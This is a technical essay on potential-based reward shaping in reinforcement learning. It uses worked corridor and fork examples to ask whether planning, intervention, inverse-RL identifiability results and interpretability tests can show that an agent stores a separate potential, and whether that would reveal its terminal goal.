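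An uneven edit can change the agent's choice, but the change would be misleading. If we raised only the value of stepping back, to 0.729 against 0.6 for the other action, the agent would turn round because the edit had spoiled the comparison between the two. In a trained actor-critic agent, editing the critic's output has no effect on behaviour because the agent no longer needs its critic.

A planning agent can react differently because it combines predicted rewards with predicted values. Suppose an agent at a junction can move to x or y, with γ = 0.9. Neither move earns a base reward, but the next step ends the episode and earns a base reward of 1 from x or 0.8 from y. Suppose also that Φ(y) is 0.5 and every other potential is 0. Under shaping, entering y earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and leaving it earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the shaped values are 1 for x and 0.3 for y.

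Suppose the planner looks one step ahead and adds each move's reward to the discounted value of the next state. The table shows what happens if we replace the planner's shaped rewards, its shaped values or both with the base versions.

| Rewards | Values | Total for x | Total for y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R' | V' | 0.9 | 0.45 + 0.27 = 0.72 | x |
| R' | V | 0.9 | 0.45 + 0.72 = 1.17 | y |
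| R | V' | 0.9 | 0.27 | x |
| R | V | 0.9 | 0.72 | x |

The planner switches to y when we replace V' with V but keep R'. Its rewards still include the gain for entering y, but its values no longer include the loss for leaving it. The extra 0.45 is the leftover term from the telescoping sum, which *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) treats as a bias caused by a limited horizon. The shaped value V' normally cancels this term. A planner that searched two steps ahead, to the end of the episode, would not use the values of x and y, so the edit would not affect it.

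The switch to y is not evidence that the planner stores Φ separately, because overwriting 0.3 with 0.8 has the same effect on a planner that never represented 0.3 as a difference.

Deleting a separately stored Φ would be a better test, but the result depends on whether the planner's rewards and values share a copy of it. If each has its own copy, deleting Φ from the values alone raises the total for y from 0.72 to 1.17, and the planner switches from x to y. If they share one copy, deleting it lowers the reward for entering y by 0.45 and raises the value of y by 0.5. The total stays at 0.72, and the planner still chooses x. An unchanged choice could therefore mean either that the deletion failed or that it removed Φ from both the rewards and the values. To tell which, researchers would have to check the predicted reward and value separately.

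### Ending the shaping

Suppose the designer stops the shaping and lets a trained agent keep learning from the base reward. The critic still outputs V − Φ. Its errors averaged zero under the shaped reward, and each reward is now lower by F, so the errors average −F. On the corridor's first step, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.81 = −0.27. On the second step it is −0.24, and on the last it is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

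We can recover the potential from these errors by taking their discounted sum along the path. From s2 onwards, the sum is −0.24 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.3. But the errors depend only on the critic's outputs, so any accurate shaped critic produces the same errors, however it computes those outputs.

The way the critic corrects itself might be more informative. A critic that subtracts a stored Φ could adjust its values for every state at once, as it could when the strength of the shaping changes. Researchers could resume training in one half of a maze and record the critic's outputs in the other half. If those outputs rose by Φ before the agent had gone there, and Φ was a random potential, ordinary generalisation between nearby cells would be a poor explanation. However, a critic that held V alongside V' could make the same jump by switching to V. The absence of a jump would be only weak evidence against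 a stored Φ, because a critic that did store Φ might spread the correction over other weights.

The errors also affect the actor. If it learns from one-step errors, stepping forward from s2 now gives an error of −0.24, while stepping back gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.6 = 0.129, so training favours the wrong direction for a while. A table learner has the same problem. Wiewiora's proof implies that once the shaping stops, its updates match those of a learner that has the correct base values and receives shaping with the potential −Φ. A brief drift away from high-potential states would therefore be a sign that the agent's values had contained −Φ.

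*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which lowers the shaping rewards during training so that by the end they no longer affect which policy is best. If a designer lowered the corridor's shaping by a tenth at a time and let the critic adjust after each cut, the error on the first step would be only −0.027, a drift that would be hard to detect.

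### Changing the discount factor

A planner with a reward model can also replan with a different discount factor. Suppose the fork agent keeps the shaped rewards it learned, 0.45 for entering y and 0.3 for leaving it, but now discounts at 0.5. The total is 0.5 for x and 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 for y, so it chooses y. With the base reward, the totals would be 0.5 for x and 0.4 for y, so it would choose x. The shaping terms no longer cancel because the agent gains 0.45 on entering y, while the loss of 0.5 on leaving is discounted to 0.25.

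If the planner chooses y, it is probably using R' as a whole. The choice of x is harder to interpret, because an agent that stored Φ separately and recalculated the shaping term with the new discount would choose x, and so would one that used R' with a smaller potential. The choice changes only if Φ(y) is above 0.25 at a discount of 0.5, or above 17.8 at a discount of 0.89.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. If behaviour at one discount can't distinguish rewards that differ by shaping, some of those rewards have different best policies at any other discount, provided the agent's actions affect what happens next. They also define a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1, and show that the possible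 rewards can be 1 apart even if the two discounts are almost equal. The fork shows how this can happen. A small mismatch between the discounts leaves only a small fraction of the potential uncancelled, but the potential can be any size. If Φ(y) is 20, changing the discount from 0.9 to 0.89 is enough to send the agent to y.

This test works only on agents that can replan with a new discount. A DQN's values and an actor's policy already reflect the discount used in training. Researchers could retrain the agent with a new discount, but they would have to choose a reward, and the new behaviour would mostly reflect that choice.

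### Changing the environment

Moving walls or making the floor slippery does not separate R from R' if the reward can depend on the state the agent arrives in. The shaping terms then cancel along any path, however the environment produces it. Suppose the junction is slippery and a move towards x ends in y a quarter of the time. Under the base reward, moving towards x is worth 0.9 × (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.855. Under the shaped reward, it is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.72, which is also 0.855.

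A theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, appears to contradict this. They study agents with entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping their choices random. Such an agent takes better actions more often but never rules any out, so its action probabilities reveal how much better one action is than another. Many rewards still fit the agent's policy in a single environment. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state. Cao and colleagues show that these free numbers can be any value function, and that each value function gives exactly one reward.

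Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) proved in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that shaping lowers the optimal values of entropy-regularized agents by Φ too. They also proved that the free function Cao and colleagues found is equivalent to a choice of potential.

Cao and colleagues then prove that a second environment can remove this freedom. If two agents share a reward but have sufficiently different environments or discounts, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. The condition is that

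w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')]

can hold for every state and action only if w or w̃ is constant. Here E is the average over next states, and the tildes mark the second agent. Each side is the average of a shaping term with its sign reversed. So the condition requires that no shaping term for one agent, other than a trivial one, can also be a shaping term for the other.

The theorem does not conflict with the slippery fork, because the rewards in the theorem depend only on the state and the action. Writing a shaped reward in that form requires averaging γΦ(s') over the action's possible next states, so the result depends on the environment. If the environment changes and the averaged rewards stay the same, they no longer equal the base reward plus a shaping term. But a shaping term that depends on the next state remains a shaping term with the same potential in every environment, so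 changing the environment alone can never meet the condition.

For example, suppose the move at the fork that used to lead to x now leads to y, and the move that used to lead to y now drops the agent into a pit. Falling into the pit ends the episode with no base reward, and the pit has a potential of 0. The discount is again 0.9.

| Reward the planner uses | Move that now leads to y | Move that now leads to the pit |
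|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0.72 | 0 |
| Shaped reward that depends on the state entered | 0.45 + 0.27 = 0.72 | 0 |
| Shaped reward that depends on the move | 0 + 0.27 = 0.27 | 0.45 |

The planner jumps into the pit if it attached the shaping bonus to the move, but behaves as it would under the base reward if it attached the bonus to arriving in y. Both versions give the same rewards in training, where that move always led to y. Skalse and Abate, whose rewards may depend on the next state, treat this as a separate ambiguity, because behaviour in one environment reveals only the average reward for each action and not how the reward varies with the outcome. They prove that any change to the environment can expose such differences. The pit would therefore test how a reward model generalises to a combination of move and outcome it never saw, and would reveal the shaping only if the model attached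 the bonus to the move.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) make the condition easy to check. For agents that differ only in their discount and have two actions, they subtract one action's transition probabilities from the other's, which gives a row of numbers for each state. The agents' policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the number of linearly independent rows is one less than the number of states.

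The corridor has four states, counting the goal. If stepping back from s1 leaves the agent in s1, the corridor has three independent rows and passes. The fork also has four states, counting the end, but the agent has a choice only at the junction, so the fork has one independent row and fails. For example, we could add the same bonus to the exits from x and y without changing any choice at any discount. Two discounts still distinguished R from R' in the fork because we already knew both candidates and only had to find a case where their predictions differed.

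In the corridor, we could in principle use a shaped planner's policies at two discount factors to recover its reward R', up to a constant. But we would recover R' as a single table, and splitting it into a base reward and a potential would take further assumptions, such as that the task gives no reward before the goal.

Researchers would also need to know the discounts. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that if researchers assume the wrong discounts, either no reward fits the agents' behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that one may be wrong. Yao and colleagues also found that with more than two agents, only a small set of discounts allowed any reward to fit in practice, so researchers would often notice a bad guess.

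All of these behavioural tests would miss some potentials. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents can determine the reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, as the weather might. Suppose a designer gave sunny states a higher potential than rainy ones. The agent can't affect the weather, so this part of the shaping would add the same amount to every action's total at any discount. A shaped critic would still have to predict that amount, so its outputs would be lower in sunshine by the difference in potential. A swap inside the critic might therefore detect such a potential, even though it has no effect on the agent's choices.

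## Does the inside of the network single out one split into base reward and potential?

A swap inside the critic can test for only one potential at a time, and the designer's Φ is the natural one to try. But the agent trained only on the shaped reward R', and many other pairs of base reward and potential produce the same R', so the network might store one of those pairs instead.

To make another pair, take any function Ψ that gives each state a number and is zero where an episode ends. Add its shaping term to the base reward and subtract Ψ from the potential:

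new base reward = R + γΨ(s') − Ψ(s) and new potential = Φ − Ψ.

The shaping term of the new potential cancels what we added to R, so the total is still R'. The base value and the potential both fall by Ψ(s), so the shaped value V' doesn't change either.

In the corridor, let Ψ be half the designer's potential, so its values in the three cells are 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The "base" reward is then 0.9 × 0.15 − 0 = 0.135 for the first step, 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.12 for the second, and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the last. The table includes other choices of Ψ.

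| Ψ | "Base" rewards for the three steps | Base values | Potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the designer's split) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Half of Φ | 0.135, 0.12, 0.7 | 0.81, 0.75, 0.7 | 0, 0.15, 0.3 |
| All of Φ | 0.27, 0.24, 0.4 | 0.81, 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 in each cell before the goal | −0.1, −0.1, 0 | −0.19, −0.1, 0 | −1, −0.7, −0.4 |
| V | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.81, −0.6, −0.4 |

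In every row, the base values minus the potentials are 0.81, 0.6 and 0.4. The fourth row has no reward for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for every step that ends somewhere else. The last row has the rewards that the ideal potential produced in the first section, including a reward of 0 for walking forward.

### What values and choices reveal about a reward

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much we can learn about a reward from different kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data. We can learn the most about an agent's own reward from its action values. Subtracting the discounted value of what comes next gives the average reward for every action in every state. In the corridor, the shaped action value of stepping forward from s2 is 0.6 and the shaped value of s3 is 0.4, so the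 reward for the step is 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.24.

An agent's choices reveal less than the inside of its network does. Softmax action probabilities don't determine the potential either, and the choices of an agent that always takes the best action determine even less. Such an agent would walk down the corridor in the same way whether the reward at the goal was 1 or 5.

We can recover R' from a DQN's outputs, but its behaviour only lets us identify the class of rewards that R' belongs to, and we can't recover the split from either. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything we compute from an object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself. All the splits in the table have the same R', so nothing we compute from R', including the shaped values, the advantages and the best policy, can distinguish between them.

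### Choosing a reward by rule

Mathematicians often use a rule to pick one member from a class of equivalent objects. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives such a rule for rewards that differ only by shaping. It treats the shaping term as a discounted version of a gradient, the operation that turns a height map into slopes, and defines a matching version of divergence, which in physics measures how much more flows out of a point than into it.

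Reward can be treated as a flow along moves between states, with a positive weight on each move. The divergence at a state is the weighted sum of the rewards for moves out of it, minus γ times the weighted sum of the rewards for moves into it, all divided by a weight for the state. Jenner and colleagues prove that every class of shaping-equivalent rewards has exactly one member whose divergence is zero everywhere. That member also has the smallest weighted sum of squared rewards.

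Raising Ψ by a tiny amount ε at one state shows why these two descriptions agree. The reward for each move out of that state falls by ε, and the reward for each move into it rises by γε. To first order, the weighted sum of squares therefore changes by −2ε times the difference between the weighted outflow and the discounted inflow. This change must be zero at the minimum, so the weighted outflow equals the discounted inflow there.

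A small example shows what the rule does. Suppose there are two states, a and b. From a the agent can stay or move to b, and from b it can only return to a. The designer gives a reward of 1 for returning from b to a and nothing for the other moves. Let γ be 0.9 and all the weights be 1, and write x, y and z for the canonical rewards of a→a, a→b and b→a. The move a→a counts as both outflow and inflow at a, so zero divergence requires

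x + y − 0.9(x + z) = 0 at a, and z − 0.9y = 0 at b.

These give z = 0.9y and x = −1.9y. We also know that shaping cannot change the difference between two routes with the same start, end and length. Under the designer's reward, going from a to b and back earns 0.9 more than staying in a twice. So

(y + 0.9z) − (x + 0.9x) = 0.9.

Substituting for x and z gives 5.42y = 0.9, so y is about 0.17, x is about −0.32 and z is about 0.15. The sum of squares has fallen from 1 to about 0.15, but this canonical reward is not the one the designer wrote. It penalises staying put and gives a small positive reward for both halves of the round trip.

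The answer also depends on the weights. If we set the weight of a→a to 10 and leave the others at 1, the rule returns different numbers. Jenner and colleagues keep the weights explicit for this reason. In a continuous space, which weights count as equal depends on how we describe the states, so equal weights are less neutral there than they may seem with a short list of moves. We could weight each move by how often the agent makes it, but then the canonical reward would change whenever the policy did.

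*STARC* (2023), a framework for measuring how far apart two rewards are, proves that every weighted sum of squares has its own unique smallest member. It also describes another rule, which uses the value function of a fixed policy as the potential and so requires choosing a policy instead of weights.

| Rule | a→a | a→b | b→a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Least squares, equal weights | −0.32 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
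| Least squares, weight 10 on a→a | −0.08 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Shape with the value of always staying in a | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shape with the value of always moving to b | −0.47 | 0 | 0 |

Under all five rewards, the optimal behaviour is to keep cycling through b. These rules are useful for comparing two rewards because they give R and R' the same canonical form. For the same reason, we can't use them to determine which of the two the designer started from.

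### Betting on what designers write

A rule might do better if it used knowledge of how people write rewards. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) looked for the shaping-equivalent reward easiest for a person to read. One version of their method minimises the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. Another minimises the change in reward from one step to the next.

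They tested both on a 10 × 10 grid where one square gave a reward of 1. They disguised this reward in turn with a potential based on distance to the goal, the same potential reversed, and a random potential. In each case the method returned a reward close to the original. It also worked for a reward that favoured a particular diagonal path, even though that reward was not mostly zero.

The method helped much less with rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. These stayed noisy on the grid whatever potential was used. An agent's own reward model would contain errors too, so applying the method to one would probably give an unclear result.

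In a small enough task, choosing the version with the smallest total absolute reward can give the wrong answer even when the reward is exact. In the two-state example, that version is the last row of the table, a penalty of 0.47 for staying in a. In the corridor, the designer's reward has a total size of 1. The version with a penalty of 0.1 for every move that doesn't reach the goal has a total of only 0.5, because there are five such moves if stepping back from s1 leaves the agent where it is. In a maze with more than ten such moves, the designer's version would have the smaller total, which is probably part of why the method did well on a grid with hundreds of moves.

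So whether the rule finds the designer's reward depends on the size of the task and the designer's habits. If a designer meant to penalize every step in a large maze, the rule might well turn that penalty into a reward at the goal.

### Could the network contain what the reward does not?

The proof that nothing computed from R' can favour one split over another does not apply to the network's internals. Suppose one critic stores 0.9 and 0.3 for s2 and subtracts the second from the first, while another does the same with 0.75 and 0.15. Both output 0.6, but if we copy the second stored number from s2 into a run on s1, the first critic outputs 0.51, as before, and the second outputs 0.81 − 0.15 = 0.66. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses one particular split, which is the best reason to examine its internals.

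The split we found might not be the designer's, though. Two designers could split the same reward differently. Suppose one writes a reward of 1 at the goal and potentials of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, while the other writes base rewards of 0.135, 0.12 and 0.7 and potentials of 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Apart from rounding, their agents receive the same reward on every step. If everything else about the training is the same, including the random seed, the two networks end up with the same weights, and we could not tell from the weights which designer had trained which network.

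This assumes that each designer adds the two parts together before training. If the network instead has a separate head for each part, as in some designs described earlier, the training signal contains the split.

Errors make the problem worse. Suppose a critic stores 0.88 and 0.28 for s2. We could describe this as the designer's split learned with an error of 0.02 in each part, or as a different split, with Ψ(s2) = 0.02, learned perfectly. The output is 0.6 under both descriptions.

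Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a general form of this difficulty in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On many philosophical accounts, a part of a system represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. They point out that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a simple, imperfect description of the system to a complicated, exact one. For the critic, we would have to prefer 0.3 with a small error to exactly 0.28. That seems reasonable if the stored numbers stay close to a simple function such as distance, but the preference for simplicity comes from us.

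### When every network matches every algorithm

To find a combination of activations to swap, researchers usually look for a reversible map that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, so that one part of the list behaves like the quantity they want.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the swap test is empty if the map can be anything at all. Any network then matches any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions:

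- the possible inputs can be listed
- every layer keeps enough information to tell the inputs apart
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task

In the corridor, a critic can produce such a match even if it learned V' directly and never computed a potential. Its activations differ between the three cells, so a sufficiently complicated map can translate those for s1 into "V = 0.81, Φ = 0". Swapping in the potential of s2 then gives "V = 0.81, Φ = 0.3". No cell has this combination, so the map can turn it back into any activations that make the critic output 0.51. The critic passes the test, and with another map it would pass equally well for the split with half the potential.

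The problem also arises in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues gave language models sentences that introduce two people and then describe one giving something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. They proposed a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names, and trained complicated maps to find it in models of several sizes. The maps matched the algorithm perfectly even in untrained models with random weights. The maps also matched it in trained models that were too small to do the task.

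### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear ones. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the largest model had finished training, roughly in step with the model's own ability, which looks much more like a discovery about the model. But the restriction assumes that networks store quantities linearly. If a critic stored Φ nonlinearly, a linear map would miss it, and if we allow more complicated maps to catch it, we have no principled limit on how complicated they can be. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. The paper recommends deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the quantity is stored linearly.

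Even linear maps can find things the network does not use, as in the earlier example of a critic whose unit for V is idle. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that under fairly mild conditions a linear map can combine a direction that distinguishes two kinds of input with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Rotations can do the same under stricter conditions.

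They found an example in how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. People who add on paper carry a 1 when the last digits add up to more than 9, and researchers had suspected that the model does something similar. Using a map made of a rotation and a small linear adjustment, they found what looked like the carried 1, and swapping it changed the model's answers as expected. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The model evidently did not need those dimensions, although networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

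The same check would be useful for a shaped critic. If the critic subtracts 0.3 in s2, setting the stored potential to zero should raise its output from 0.6 to 0.9. If it subtracts 0.15, the output should rise to 0.75. If the map has only joined two unrelated directions, deleting what it found may barely change the output or may change it by some unrelated amount.

### Asking the map to predict something new

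In another reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the permissive definition, under which a network implements an algorithm whenever some map matches them, because the map gives us a way to control the network. But they argue that such a match explains little unless it also helps us predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. They connect the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy, in which Putnam and Searle argued that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object would implement almost any computation.

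Evidence from the language models supports this requirement. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, the match largely disappeared. A map that had only memorised the cells of a maze should fail in the same way, so researchers could detect this by fitting a map on one set of mazes and testing it on others.

Success on new mazes would rule out many splits, but perhaps not all. Suppose the designer's potential depends only on straight-line distance, so that moving a wall changes the base value but not the potential. Success after such a change would count against any split whose potential depends on the walls. It would not separate the designer's split from the one with half the potential, because half the straight-line distance doesn't depend on walls either. To separate those two, we would still have to find out how much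 the critic subtracts.

### Finding the parts and naming them

Suppose we know for certain that a critic stores two numbers, p and q, and outputs p − q. We could call p the base value and q the potential, which seems the obvious choice, but we could also call −q the base value and −p the potential, because p − q = (−q) − (−p). In s2, where p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the first choice gives a base value of 0.9 and a potential of 0.3, and the second gives a base value of −0.3 and a potential of −0.9. The output is 0.6 either way.

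This is a valid split of the same reward, obtained by choosing Ψ = V + Φ. Its base rewards for the three steps are 0.27, 0.24 and −0.6. Reaching the goal now has a negative base reward, yet walking forward is still the best policy. The two descriptions imply the same activations and the same effect for every intervention, and differ only in which part of the reward is labeled the task and which part is labeled the hint.

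We can know an agent at three levels: what it does in every situation, what algorithm produces that behaviour, and what each part of the algorithm is, for example that one module holds beliefs and another holds preferences. Full knowledge of one level does not determine the next, because many algorithms produce the same behaviour and we can label the parts of one algorithm in many ways. We can even redraw the boundaries between modules, so that the "preferences" module only passes information along and the module that selects actions does all the computation. It may also be that no module holds preferences, and that "preferences" are something observers calculate from the whole system.

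Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result about the step from behaviour to preferences. They describe an agent as a reward together with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. If we assume nothing about the planner, every reward fits every policy. An agent that walks down the corridor may want to reach the goal and plan well. The following descriptions fit its behaviour equally well:

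- it has no reward at all, and its planner steps forward whatever the reward is
- it gets a reward of 1 for each step forward, and its planner looks only at the next reward
- it gets a penalty of 1 for each step forward, and its planner seeks the lowest immediate reward

The simplest description may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, these three odd descriptions are among the simplest, because each adds almost nothing to the policy. Reversing both parts of the sensible description, so that the agent hates the goal and plans as badly as it can, makes the program hardly any longer. They also argue, without a full proof, that a sensible account of a human would be much longer than the odd ones, because it would have to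 specify exactly how and when people make mistakes.

We can inspect a trained network's computations as well as its behaviour. A DQN computes values that depend on later rewards, so a planner that ignores rewards describes it poorly. The reversed description is harder to exclude by inspection, because taking the highest of several numbers is the same as taking the lowest of their negatives. Swapping the names of p and q raises the same difficulty within the values themselves.

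Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about the agent's reward or planner that observation alone cannot supply. For the critic, one candidate is that the base reward is whatever the designer's code calls the task reward. That gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the network's history, so the two designers with identical networks would label the same weights differently.

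Another assumption is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. We could then stop the shaping, let the agent continue to learn, and treat whichever number fades first as the hint. This test uses the network itself, but it works only if the assumption holds for trained critics, and q might fade slowly only because the learning rate is low. The test would also measure what further training does to the agent, since ending the shaping is what would make q fade.

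Further assumptions could exclude more of the strange labellings. For example, we might require that a preference guide the agent's plans when its information changes, or that a hint lose its influence once the agent knows the way to the goal. Each requirement presupposes a view of what it means to want something for its own sake, and philosophers have several competing theories of this.

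## If the potential were found stored separately, would that settle the agent's terminal end?

Suppose the experiments described so far succeed. They show that a critic stores 0.9 and 0.3 for s2, that researchers can change either number on its own, and that the critic subtracts the second from the first to get 0.6. Suppose also that everyone agrees to call the first number the base value V and the second the potential Φ, which sets aside the labelling problem that Armstrong and Mindermann's work raised. We would then know which numbers the critic stores and how it uses them, but we might still not know the agent's terminal end, which is what it wants for its own sake.

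The agent's terminal end could be the base reward R or the shaped reward R', the only signal it received in training. Whether the agent wants high potential in addition to whatever the task rewards is a separate question. An agent could have R' as its end without wanting to be in high-potential states, because R' rewards gaining potential and penalizes losing it.

The stored numbers are predictions, so they are hard to use as evidence about the agent's ends. V predicts the base reward still to come, and the critic subtracts Φ from it because the shaping rewards from any state onward add up to −Φ. The designer meant the 0.3 as a hint that s2 is promising, but it lowers the critic's value for s2 by 0.3. The agent walks from s1 to s3 even though the critic's output is highest at s1 (0.81) and lowest at s3 (0.4), because the rewards for moving make up the difference. The critic's output is therefore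 not a measure of how much the agent wants to be in each cell.

We need a theory of desire to infer an agent's ends from its predictions. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sorts the main naturalistic theories by whether they hold that desire is essentially tied to action, pleasure, or learning from reward. Nothing in a critic obviously corresponds to pleasure, so the action and reward-learning theories matter more here, along with views that appeal to internal organisation or to history.

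### Shaping rewards that the agent always pays back

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the action-based theory of desire as the most widely held. In this theory, wanting something requires only a disposition to act so as to get it. If Nora wants tea, she is disposed to get herself some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are only side effects.

Shaping seems to fail this test. From a given start, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so any reward for a gain in potential is later cancelled. In the earlier fork, the agent earns 0.45 for entering y and loses it all on leaving. An agent that understood this would have no reason, from shaping alone, to enter y or avoid it. If an end must be able to influence a choice, the shaping total can't be an end, and storing Φ separately would not make it one.

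People can want things they cannot affect, such as sunshine tomorrow or a win for their favourite team. Those things could turn out either way, and the person will be glad or sorry about the result. The shaping total from a given start can turn out only one way, so the agent has nothing to hope for.

An agent might instead value each rise in potential for its own sake, and mind the falls less than it values the rises. It would then have an additional end, and we would expect it to raise and lower the potential repeatedly for as long as it could, like the bicycle that went in circles. The shaped reward gives no incentive to do this, because it counts falls as heavily as rises.

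The repayment argument doesn't cover the choice of a starting state. Suppose researchers let the agent pick its starting cell in the corridor and give it no shaping reward for being placed there. It should pick s3 if it uses the base values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, but s1 if it uses the shaped values of 0.81, 0.6 and 0.4. The shaped values favor s1 because they subtract s3's potential of 0.6, which was never added to the agent's reward. Both sets of values favor s3 if placement counts as an ordinary step from a state of zero potential, since going to s3 is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.9 under shaping, while going to s1 is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

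On the action-based theory, whether R or R' is the end depends on which choices count. If only choices within the task count, the same choices are best under both rewards, and there is no further fact about which reward the agent wants. If choosing where to start also counts, there may be such a fact. Internal evidence would help only by letting us predict that choice. A planner that ranks cells by its stored V would start in s3, while one that ranks them by the critic's finished output would start in s1.

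### Leaving before the debt is due

The repayment argument also fails if the episode ends too early. Suppose the fork ends as soon as the agent enters x or y, and the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero. Moving to x earns 0 and moving to y earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, although the base reward is 0 either way. The agent therefore chooses y because of the potential alone, as it would if the potential were an end.

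If the agent was trained only in the short fork, this shows little except that the designer made a mistake. A planner trained in the full fork, where it preferred x, would be more interesting. Suppose it finds out that the episode will stop after one move, and it still counts 0.45 in favour of y. We can't easily say that it is using the potential as a hint, because nothing comes after y to hint at.

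An action theorist could say that this disposition existed all along. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though the foam keeps it from breaking. Similarly, the planner may always have wanted gains in potential, but an equal dislike of losses hid this in the full fork. The answer to the first question would then be a qualified yes, though the additional end would be a rise in potential, not high potential.

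But a disposition to act may not be enough for wanting. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells the philosopher Warren Quinn's counterexample of Radioman, who turns on any radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from doing this and can give no reason for it, and it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. The planner's move to y might be a similar quirk.

The planner weighs potential against other things, which Radioman need not do. It would go to x if entering x gave a base reward of 0.5, but to y if entering x gave 0.4. This makes the move look more like the result of a preference, though it doesn't show that the planner values potential in itself.

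Interpretationists look for the beliefs and desires that together make the best sense of a system's behaviour as a whole. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider what this view implies for language models. The view requires no particular states inside the system, so finding Φ stored separately would not settle the agent's terminal end. It also allows different combinations of belief and desire to explain the same behaviour. The planner that takes y may want potential for its own sake, or it may want the base reward and still wrongly believe that high potential means a reward is near.

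McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how many such readings there can be. They treat a goal as an event that the system tries to bring about at least once, and they attribute it together with an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. Every deterministic behaviour is then the single best way to reach some goal in some environment, because the environment can always be one where any deviation from that behaviour makes success impossible.

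The corridor agent may be trying to reach the goal or to step forward every time. The first reading seems far more useful, but McGregor and colleagues don't yet have a measure of which readings are better. They suspect that studying agents with limited memory or reasoning might provide one. Without such a measure, an interpretationist can say that R is a more natural end than R', because "reach the goal" is easier to state than a list of rewards for every step, but would find it hard to say that the agent has one end and lacks the other.

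### When progress is the reward

In one account of animal motivation, the basic kind of reward looks very much like a shaping term. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from the fact that nothing in nature hands an animal points, as a video game does. They propose that animals compare their current condition with desired conditions, called setpoints. Some setpoints are bodily, such as being warm or having enough water. People also acquire others, such as becoming a lawyer. If d is the distance to the setpoint, the reward for a step is the amount by which the distance falls:

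reward = d(s) − d(s').

If we set Φ to −d, this is Φ(s') − Φ(s), a shaping term without the discount. Whether the setpoint can be an end depends on that missing discount. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a thirsty animal is 5 units from its setpoint, so its potential is −5. It can drink and reach the setpoint in one step, or it can stay thirsty forever.

| Reward for a step | Drink, then stay at the setpoint | Stay thirsty |
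|---|---|---|
| Φ(s') − Φ(s) | 5 | 0 |
| γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | 5 | 0.5 per step, or 5 in total |

The animal has a reason to drink under the plain difference but not under an exact shaping term, because the discount in the exact term gives it a reward of 0.5 on every step it stays thirsty. Its reason to drink comes from the small leftover, (1 − γ)Φ(s') on every step, the same term that might have straightened the humanoid robot's legs.

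A critic trained on the exact shaping term only has to subtract the current potential. A critic trained on the plain difference must also predict how much potential the agent will have later, because that difference rewards later potential. If a network stored Φ separately, a second quantity tracking future potential would suggest that potential could affect the agent's choices. A stored distance alone would not suggest this, since both kinds of critic could use one.

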